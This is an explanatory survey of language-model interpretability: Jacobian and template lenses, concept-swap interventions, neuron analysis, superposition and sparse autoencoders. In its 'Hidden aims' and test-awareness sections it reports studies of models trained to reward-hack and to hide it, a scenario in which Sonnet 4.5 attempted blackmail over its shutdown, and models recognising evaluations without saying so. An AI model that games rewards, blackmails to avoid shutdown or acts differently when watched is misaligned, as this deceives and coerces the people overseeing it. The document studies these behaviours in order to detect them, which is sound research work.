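A Jacobian is a table of slopes. If one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t rises by a tiny amount, the numbers in the final residual stream shift a little, both at position t and at later positions, which read from t through attention. The Jacobian lists how far each final number shifts per unit of change in each number at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues turn these slopes into a lens as follows:

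1. They run the model on a text of 128 tokens and save the activations.
2. They calculate the slopes by backpropagation, the method that training uses to find how each weight affects the error. This takes one backward pass for every number in the residual stream.
3. They average the slopes over all starting positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards.
4. They repeat this for 1,000 texts that resemble the model's training data, and average again.

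This gives one square matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes J as a transfer operator that acts on the activation before W_U does. If J leaves every activation unchanged, the formula is the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is one token's lens vector, a direction at layer ℓ. A token ranks high when the activation has a large component along its lens vector.

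For Sonnet 4.5, the team measured slopes only up to the second-to-last layer, because the last layer sometimes added noise to the lists. A Jacobian lens made from just 10 texts found unspoken intermediate steps better than the logit lens and the tuned lens did.

### What the average removes and what slopes miss

On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes a general tendency with a local one. Strengthening the France direction in an activation makes the model more likely to output "France" at some point, and in a question about capitals it also makes "Paris" more likely. Suppose this direction raises the score of "France" by 1 in each of ten prompts. It also raises "Paris" by 4 in one prompt, "euro" by 4 in another and "wine" by 4 in a third. The averages are 1 for "France" and 0.4 for each of the others, so "France" ranks first. However, an association that recurs in enough texts would remain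 after averaging.

Averaging also dilutes the signal. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the effects are concentrated at a minority of positions and that the rest mostly add noise. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects significantly improved the lens.

Slopes also describe only the effects of small changes. Suppose a later neuron outputs x − 2 when x is above 2, and zero otherwise. At x = 1 the slope is zero, so the Jacobian shows no effect, although raising x to 5 would make the neuron output 3. If x is above 2 in half of the texts, the average slope is 0.5, even though the slope in each text is either 0 or 1. The lens then multiplies J by the whole activation, which is much larger than a small change. It therefore predicts the next token poorly. In most of Sonnet 4.5's layers, its next-token probabilities were further from the model's own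 than even those of the logit lens.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks this weakness helps when the aim is to read an activation. His argument appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. A tiny change does not switch later neurons on or off, so it does not trigger the further associations that a large change would. The resulting reading is therefore closer to what the activation currently contains.

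### When the answer comes from another position

The difference from a forecast is clearest when a model copies its answer to the last position in a late layer. For example, a model might answer "red" or "blue" at the last position, while an earlier position holds the answer as a number r, +1 for red and −1 for blue. At layer 30, an attention head copies r to the last position, where r determines the scores of the two answers. At layer 10, the last position holds a different number, c, which is also +1 or −1 and equals r in 95% of texts, but no later component uses c.

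A lens fitted by least squares to forecast r from c multiplies c by 0.9 (0.95 − 0.05), and its forecast is correct in 95% of texts. But the slope of the output with respect to c is zero, so c adds nothing to the Jacobian lens's score for either colour. Flipping c would change the fitted lens's forecast from "red" to "blue" but leave the model's answer as "red". At the earlier position, the slope with respect to r is 1 because r affects later output, so the Jacobian lens can read "red" there.

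Effects on later positions seem to matter in practice too. Nanda points out that versions of the lens restricted to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, and attributes most of the full lens's remaining advantage to the effects on later tokens.

The lens cannot show that an activation affects the output on a particular prompt, because its slopes are averaged over other texts. Showing this requires an intervention, such as changing the activation on that prompt and measuring how the output changes.

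### Swapping unspoken steps

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to 8. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the lens lists "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then exchanged "spider" for "ant":

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

The two columns of V are the lens vectors of the two words, and c holds the amount of each in h. If the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and h is (5, 1, 4), the swap gives (1, 5, 4), leaving everything outside the two directions unchanged. With the swap applied at all token positions, the model answered "6".

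In a test on 50 such two-step questions, the replacement was drawn at random from the same category as the original. The swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A swap can also change what a model plans to write. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with "the coming fight", but wrote "morning light" after the swap replaced "fight" with "light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it.

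The vector for "spider" might contain some "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the team compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which supports the two-step account. In arithmetic, intermediate values also appeared before the answer. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 highest at around layer 71 (on a scale from 0 to 100), 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that these values mattered at the same depths.

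One experiment tested whether a model uses the information that a probe detects. For each of 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a difference-of-means probe for the unspoken concept. They approximated the probe with a sum of 25 lens vectors, the part the lens can read, and treated the rest as a separate direction. The readable part captured only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping along it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers held the readable part at its normal value while swapping along the remainder, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%. Most of what the probe detected therefore had little effect on the answer except through the part the lens can read.

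On two-step questions, ablating a direction from the logit or tuned lens changed the output about half as much as ablating one from the Jacobian lens. That gap is smaller than Barez and colleagues imply when they call the earlier lenses largely useless for interventions of this kind.

It is less certain how well the swaps work in other models. Nanda's team repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and typos. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker. On two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. Either way, the Qwen result does not separately confirm that the model works in two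 steps.

### Words on the list that the task does not use

A model can use the same representation of a concept for several tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in Sonnet 4.5's activations, that one edit changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps put the intended answer first, and 101 did at double strength. Success rates varied widely by category, with 42 of 48 swaps working for countries and none of 48 for number words at normal strength. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept was already weak in the lens. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way or represent them in directions that do not match their tokens.

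A concept can also be strong in the lens without affecting the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and swapped the name of each passage's language for another in the model's activations, such as "Spanish" for "French". The model then said French when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks.

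When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with fixed line widths, it breaks lines at about the right column, so it must track the number of characters, yet no numbers appear in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and editing the counts from the forties to the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same edit did not move the line breaks. An empty reading is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks some information or does not use it.

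### Removing the readable directions

To see what depends on these directions in general, the team removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, varying the range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the ablation would not just block the answer. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero.

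Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment, judgements of grammar, finding the odd one out, and copying answers from a passage. It did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on summaries, translation, analogies, simple ciphers, sonnets and trivia. Its performance on school maths problems dropped much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered at once, presumably because the written steps replaced the unspoken ones.

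The paper interprets this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. (Its title refers to a theory of conscious access in the brain, and whether the comparison is relevant to consciousness in AI is disputed.) But the tasks also divide by the form of the answer. Those that survived mostly ask the model to choose from a few options or copy from the text, while those that failed ask it to produce words of its own. Trivia questions failed too, even though they need little reasoning. The maths problems with written working are evidence against this simpler explanation, but they do not rule it out for the other tasks.

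### Hidden aims

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks, first from invented documents about such cheating and then from rewards on coding problems. The team gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts, forced each answer to begin with "I", and read the lens at that word. On a request for code to check credit-card numbers, the readings included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". A comparison model's readings included "code", "request" and "prompt", and suspicious words almost never appeared in its readings across the 40 prompts.

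These words are weaker evidence of an aim than they seem. Many appeared after the model had trained on the documents alone, before any reward for cheating, so they may partly reflect a topic that the training made prominent. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* gives a reason to expect this in models built for a test. Nanda likewise suspects that this kind of misalignment is easy to detect.

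A second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the model's top 25 tokens even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model, and the logit lens did not show them either. Nanda finds this case more impressive because an unexpected word can lead an investigator to an explanation nobody had considered. But Nanda expects many false alarms and would use the lens more to suggest hypotheses than to confirm them.

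An experiment on blackmail shows how hard confirmation is. Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive was having an affair and planning to shut the assistant down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. With no intervention, the model's reasoning called the scenario a test in 71% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180. The researchers then ablated the lens vectors of 28 words and word pieces like "fake" and "fictional". With these ablated, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

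This looks like evidence that silent recognition of the test had kept the model from misbehaving, but the ablation does not isolate that unspoken thought. Nanda objects that the ablation also makes the model less likely to write words such as "test", and that the model's writing affects what it does next. The change in behaviour could therefore come partly from the missing words in its reasoning.

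### Detecting unspoken awareness of a test

Anthropic also used the lens to score whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. The score compares the log-probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" with those of 100 unrelated words. On transcripts from Opus 4.6, it separated positions that a verbaliser had flagged for this awareness from other positions with an AUC of 0.853. The two tools therefore tend to agree, but there was no independent record of what the model had recognised.

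In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The sign therefore labels the answers in which the model recognised an evaluation. They then tested whether readings taken before the sign appeared could predict it. All the detectors came from the original model, so they contained no information about the sign's meaning.

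| Reading just before the model starts to reason | Lens, best of 22 scores (AUC) | Lens, Anthropic's score (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' chats) | 0.821 | 0.676 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.542 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 |

The best lens score was slightly higher than that of the best of ten linear probes, whose median was 0.661, but choosing the best of 22 after the fact inflates the lens result. The BBH figure is also doubtful, because the first word of those prompts alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

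Anthropic's score may have done badly partly because it measures the wrong kind of recognition. The sign mostly tracked prompts that resemble exam questions, and few of those would necessarily seem "fictional". Donnelly and colleagues also tested only one trained model. Still, a monitor would face the same difficulty, since nobody can be sure in advance which words will become more likely when a model recognizes a test.

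### Concepts longer than one token

The lens has one vector per token, so it shows "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers average the activations at the last position and compute

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

μ_w is the average activation for the word, μ is the average over all the passages, Σ describes how the activations vary, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. The result is the direction that best separates contexts in which the model is about to output the word from other contexts. Activations do not follow a normal distribution. If they did, this direction would approximate the average slope that the Jacobian lens measures.

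On 126 questions whose hidden concept was one to four tokens long, the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer concepts, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the nationality the model gave for the composer from Russian to German. But the template lens learns from the text before a word, much like the tuned lens, and both sometimes jump to the final answer. Another variant, the oracle lens, uses two extra trained models to find whole phrases and takes far more resources to build. On a message about an overdose, it returned "this dosage be toxic".

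A longer vocabulary would not fix the lens's other limits. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the words are related. Some lists make no sense to a human reader, and in the last few layers they mostly repeat the token the model is about to output. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readings are noise, and it is unclear whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read them. Even in the middle layers, lens vectors account for less than 10% of the variation in activations.

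### Choosing where to probe

A reading can be informative even when its top word is wrong. *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, from November 2026, had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B steer an agent through small mazes. At each position in the models' reasoning, it summed the probabilities the lens gave to words about direction and called the logarithm of this sum the loudness. It then trained probes to predict which of four moves the model would make if it had to answer at that point.

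Linear probes trained on random positions in GPT-OSS-20B were 75% accurate at the loudest positions and 66% accurate at random ones. For Qwen the figures were 43% and 35%, and chance was 25%. Accuracy was still higher at louder positions after all written direction words and their neighbours were removed, so the lens had not just found places where the model wrote "left". This was also true when the label was which side the goal was on, taken from the maze itself. Choosing a layer by loudness was not clearly better than using the middle layer.

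The study used the lens itself as a classifier by picking the move whose token ranked highest. At the layer with the strongest signal, this was only 27% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B and 33% for Qwen. The lens helped locate the information about the next move, but identifying the move required a trained probe. The study did not test whether the models used the information at those positions.

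## Reading single neurons: what makes them fire and what they add to the output

Probes and lenses read a whole activation vector, which can contain thousands of numbers. Neuron analysis starts from one number, the activation of a single neuron in an MLP block. Researchers can ask which texts make that number large and what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. For years most of them asked only the first question, and the answers were so messy that much of the field stopped studying neurons. In 2026, several groups argued that the field had stopped too early.

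### Which texts make a neuron fire

The standard way to study a neuron has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large corpus and save the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Sort the passages by the highest activation the neuron reaches in each.
3. Display the top 10 or 20 passages, marking the tokens where the neuron fired most strongly.
4. Find what these passages have in common and use it as the neuron's label.

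People did the last step by hand at first, and language models now often do it.

The label rests on very few examples. A neuron that fires on 1% of a corpus of 10 billion tokens fires 100 million times, and the display shows 20 of those firings. Those 20 also tend to look more alike than the rest. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran an automated test of how easy it is to tell which passages make a neuron fire. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored well when the passages came from the top of their activation range, but noticeably lower when the passages came from the whole range. A neuron's weaker firings formed several groups, each coherent on its own, and a display of the top 20 would miss most of those groups.

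The label can also depend on the corpus. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 5 on song lyrics, 4 on legal clauses and 3 on the names of chemicals. The top 20 passages will all be lyrics if the corpus contains lyrics, but they will all be legal clauses if it contains only contracts. Either set of passages suggests a clear label that leaves out most of what the neuron responds to.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this problem in a real model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran sentences from four datasets through BERT: Wikipedia, a collection of books, and two datasets built around questions. For each neuron they studied, they looked for a pattern in the sentences that activated it most in each dataset. A neuron could show a clear pattern in one dataset and a different one in another. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly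 to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. The same thing happened with directions that combine many neurons. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of the model, because an arbitrary mixture of neurons can produce one too.

Using several corpora helps, and so does controlling the inputs. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes three sets of inputs for models of computer code. The first contains a programming construct in its proper role, such as the "for" that starts a loop. The second contains the same token in a different role, such as "for" in a comment. The third is ordinary code, which shows how the neuron normally behaves. A neuron that fires equally on the first two sets responds to the word rather than the loop, which its top passages might never reveal.

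### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Even with careful displays, many neurons had no obvious label. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

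Two results from 2023 suggested that such neurons were typical. As Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, which generated explanations automatically, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

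The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. For example, four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair. Cats might activate neurons 1 and 2, cars neurons 1 and 3, and so on. Neuron 1 then fires for three unrelated concepts, and only the other active neuron shows which one is present. This works when few concepts occur together, but if all four neurons fire, the text could contain the concepts for pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or those for 1–3 and 2–4.

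Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, however, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses. Suppose cats activate neurons 1 and 2, while cars activate only neuron 1. Neuron 1 is polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because the two neurons represent only two concepts. The concepts aren't aligned with the neurons, but both can still be recovered. Neuron 2's activation gives "cat", and subtracting it from neuron 1's activation gives "car".

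Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the main response. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation x as a much longer list of numbers, f, most of which are zero:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x ≈ W_dec f + b_pre

The function g sets negative numbers to zero or keeps only the largest numbers. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b so that the second line reproduces x closely while few entries of f are active. Each entry of f is a feature, which researchers hope will stand for one concept. In the example with four neurons, the feature for cats could be neuron 1 plus neuron 2 minus 1, with negative results set to zero. It equals 1 when both neurons fire and 0 when only one does, so an SAE with six such features would give every concept its own unit. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input.

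Researchers who use SAEs study a copy of the model, and the copy has errors. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream made it predict text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. If neurons are readable after all, researchers could avoid these errors by studying the neurons directly.

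### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

At each token, a neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is its fixed output vector. In the two-number model, where the second number, b, is the score of "yes" and −b is the score of "no", a neuron with w = (0, 0.5) and an activation of 4 adds (0, 2). This raises the score of "yes" by 2 and lowers the score of "no" by 2. The text affects only the size and sign of what the neuron adds, so reading w requires no corpus. Working out the effect of w in a deep model, however, requires a lens or an intervention.

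The sign matters in most current models because their neurons are gated. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative, so g acts as a gate. When the gate is open, u can make the activation strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds a positive multiple of w in the first case and a negative multiple in the second. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles and treat each as a separate unit. A display that sorts only by the highest activations would miss the negative pole.

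A neuron can seem polysemantic from the texts that activate it, even when its effect on the output is simple. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in text about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's machine-written description covers only when it fires and doesn't mention "John". Cammarata gives a similar example of a neuron for the Titanic. Some of the texts that activate it seemed unrelated to the ship, but the next word in them was often "boat". The tool's judgments of these texts were based only on the words before the neuron fired.

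Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic used the Jacobian lens to read neurons' output vectors and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This figure is a share of cases, not of neurons, and it concerns only what the neuron adds to the output. A neuron can pass the test with any number of unrelated triggers, as the "John" neuron does, provided that it always promotes the same thing. The result is therefore encouraging for understanding what a firing neuron does to the output, but it does not contradict the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. The result also depends on the lens, whose vocabulary of single tokens could miss a second concept in the same vector.

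Shone and Dunlap addressed two other objections to reading single neurons. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, whereas earlier work had suggested that the format of activations changes between layers, so the same vector might mean different things in each. The second objection was that facts seemed to be spread over too many neurons to read. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

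However, a fixed vector need not have a fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated one. If neurons' output vectors behaved like this, a label for w would be accurate only at some activation strengths and alongside some other neurons. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, the results show that a model can respond to vectors this way, but not that it usually does so with its own neurons' vectors. Testing a neuron at several activation strengths, and together with others that often fire alongside it, would show whether this happens in practice.

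### A hundred neurons for one task

If neurons are useful units, a few of them should account for a simple behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The test used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". In harder pairs, other words separated the subject from the verb.

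To estimate a neuron's importance, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the slope of the model's preference with respect to that activation. They kept the neurons with the highest scores as a candidate circuit and replaced the activation of every other neuron with its average over the dataset. The rest of the model ran as usual. Two measures then compare m, the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, under different ablations:

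faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with all neurons ablated) / (m with none ablated − m with all ablated)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with all neurons ablated) / (m with none ablated − m with all ablated)

Suppose the preference is 5 in the intact model and 1 with every neuron ablated. If it is 4.6 when only the circuit is intact, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If it is 1.4 when only the circuit is ablated, completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (Canby and colleagues' measure of edits has the same name, but there a high score is good.)

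About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave near-perfect scores on both measures. Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 460,000 neurons, each with an activation at every token position. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller or more faithful than those made of neurons.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs for two reasons. First, most of them used the numbers in an MLP block's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the block's neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they estimated importance by averaging slopes over several steps between the two sentences, which is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues calculated the slopes once, treating the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers, which closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

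The figure of 100 neurons measures how few neurons can explain one narrow difference in behaviour. Ablation replaces each neuron's value with its average over sentences from the same templates, which preserves anything the neuron does identically in every sentence. The circuit therefore explains how the model tells "is" sentences from "are" sentences, but leaves out whatever the model needs to continue an English sentence. The test also doesn't show whether any of the neurons has a single meaning.

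A second experiment comes closer to that. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Weakening or strengthening a group changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of 50 similar questions.

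These interventions show that the model uses the neurons in roughly the way their labels suggest. But the team chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so the experiment does not show how readable the other 234 are. The team also chose the strength of each intervention by hand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

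### Do most neurons have one job?

In an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata makes a much broader claim. Based on early checks on Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

The 90% figure is a judgement about meaning, so it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly for MAGA hats and people around Trump, which Cammarata treats as part of the same job. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy" during training, then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and thinks it explains most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity.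 Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs. Cammarata says the percentage depends on such choices and cares more about why things share a neuron than about the exact figure.

Cammarata argues that superposition was a misreading. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata found that architectural improvements of the kind developed since made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in model size or training data. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original model to represent several concepts with the same neurons, a redesign of the same size should not have separated them. This argument is strong for InceptionV1 but less certain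 for language models, which have to represent many more kinds of thing than an image classifier does.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November by a team that included Cammarata, reports measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's average prediction loss by only 2.9%. Loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual next token.

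This number measures how much the model relies on weak activations. It supports the practice of labelling neurons by their strong firings, since the model keeps most of its predictive performance without the weak ones. But a 2.9% rise may not be small because, as Bushnaq warned about SAEs, a given improvement in loss takes more computing power the better a model already is. An average can also hide worse damage on particular kinds of text.

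To study a neuron's meaning, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped its firings into "modes" according to the part they play in the network. Most neurons had one mode, or one whose effect far outweighed that of the others. The descriptions they generated also predicted many strong firings. They grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode.

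Counting modes is more relevant to how the model works than counting topics, because it starts from how other neurons use a neuron's output. Earlier researchers asked whether the texts that activate a neuron have something in common, whereas Tigges and colleagues treat the similarity of the texts as secondary. Part of the apparent progress since 2023 therefore comes from this change in definition, and part from newer, larger models and better tools, but none of these comparisons separates the contributions.

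Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that networks are readable, which is a reason to want independent replications. Some support comes from outside Goodfire. Arora and colleagues worked at the research organisation Transluce and at Stanford, and Shone and Dunlap worked at Anthropic, but neither team tested the 90% estimate.

### Sparse activity does not rule out superposition

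Low activity in a layer doesn't show that its individual neurons have clear meanings. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents each concept with a different set of five. While one concept is present, researchers can ablate the other 95 neurons without any loss, but each neuron may still help represent thousands of unrelated concepts. Superposition works best when few units are active at a time, so it is compatible with the finding that a model can do without 92.2% of its activations. The evidence about modes and output vectors bears on the dispute much more directly.

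The sparsity figure also looks different in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep at every token. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

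| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The model Goodfire tested is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%), plus all the neurons in one shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that counting the shared expert raises the share kept to about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

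The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert for computer code receives mostly code, so the inputs that make it fire most strongly will have something in common even if the neuron is not selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

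The reply is relevant to whether anyone can follow a whole computation. If a prediction depends on 286,000 neurons at every token, someone with a clear label for each would still have an enormous amount to put together. Despite its title, the reply doesn't show that individual neurons lack clear meanings. A larger model may use more neurons because it detects more features of the text, and each neuron could still have one clear meaning.

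Another criticism is that the results depend on the texts used. The pseudonymous post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) points out that interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, and asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used. It lists inputs that could break the labels: new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. The BERT illusion gives this objection some support. Neurons that look clean on web pages could have other functions on inputs that web pages seldom contain.

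### When neurons work in groups

A model may spread even a simple job over several neurons. In another Goodfire study, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that are repeatedly important on the same prompts. Using ten million prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, they built a network linking neurons that were important together unusually often, then split it into groups of at most 128.

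After "an", one group of six neurons makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel. For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model gives "essential" a probability of 0.75. With the group ablated, its top prediction is "crucial". The researchers also ablated everything in the same six layers except the six neurons and four others that are important on a large share of all prompts. Across prompts ending in "an", the median KL divergence from the intact model's prediction was 0.053, compared with 4.99 when they ablated only the six neurons.

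Removing any one of the six neurons changed almost nothing. The most powerful one could produce most of the effect alone, but the others compensated when it was removed, much as backup heads do in GPT-2. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, however, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Such groups explained only a small part of the model's behaviour. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group was both necessary and sufficient for what at least one layer contributed to the prediction, compared with 3% for shuffled groups. The remaining prompts may involve computations that no small group performs. The method may also have missed groups, since it covered only the last token and assigned each neuron to one group at a time.

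Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders reveal that single neurons don't. Across 13 transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, many features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output weights. In late layers, these copies made up around half of all active features. When they trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were these copies. Many of the other features changed between runs, which makes them less likely to reflect something in the model.

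Neurons missed some concepts, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best neurons separated texts containing a phrase from texts without it very well (mean AUC 0.988). But the passage that activated each chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase, while for transcoder features it did 75.6% of the time. As with probes, high accuracy at telling two sets of texts apart did not show what a unit represents. In another case, Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red" using three polysemantic neurons, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented "red" cleanly.

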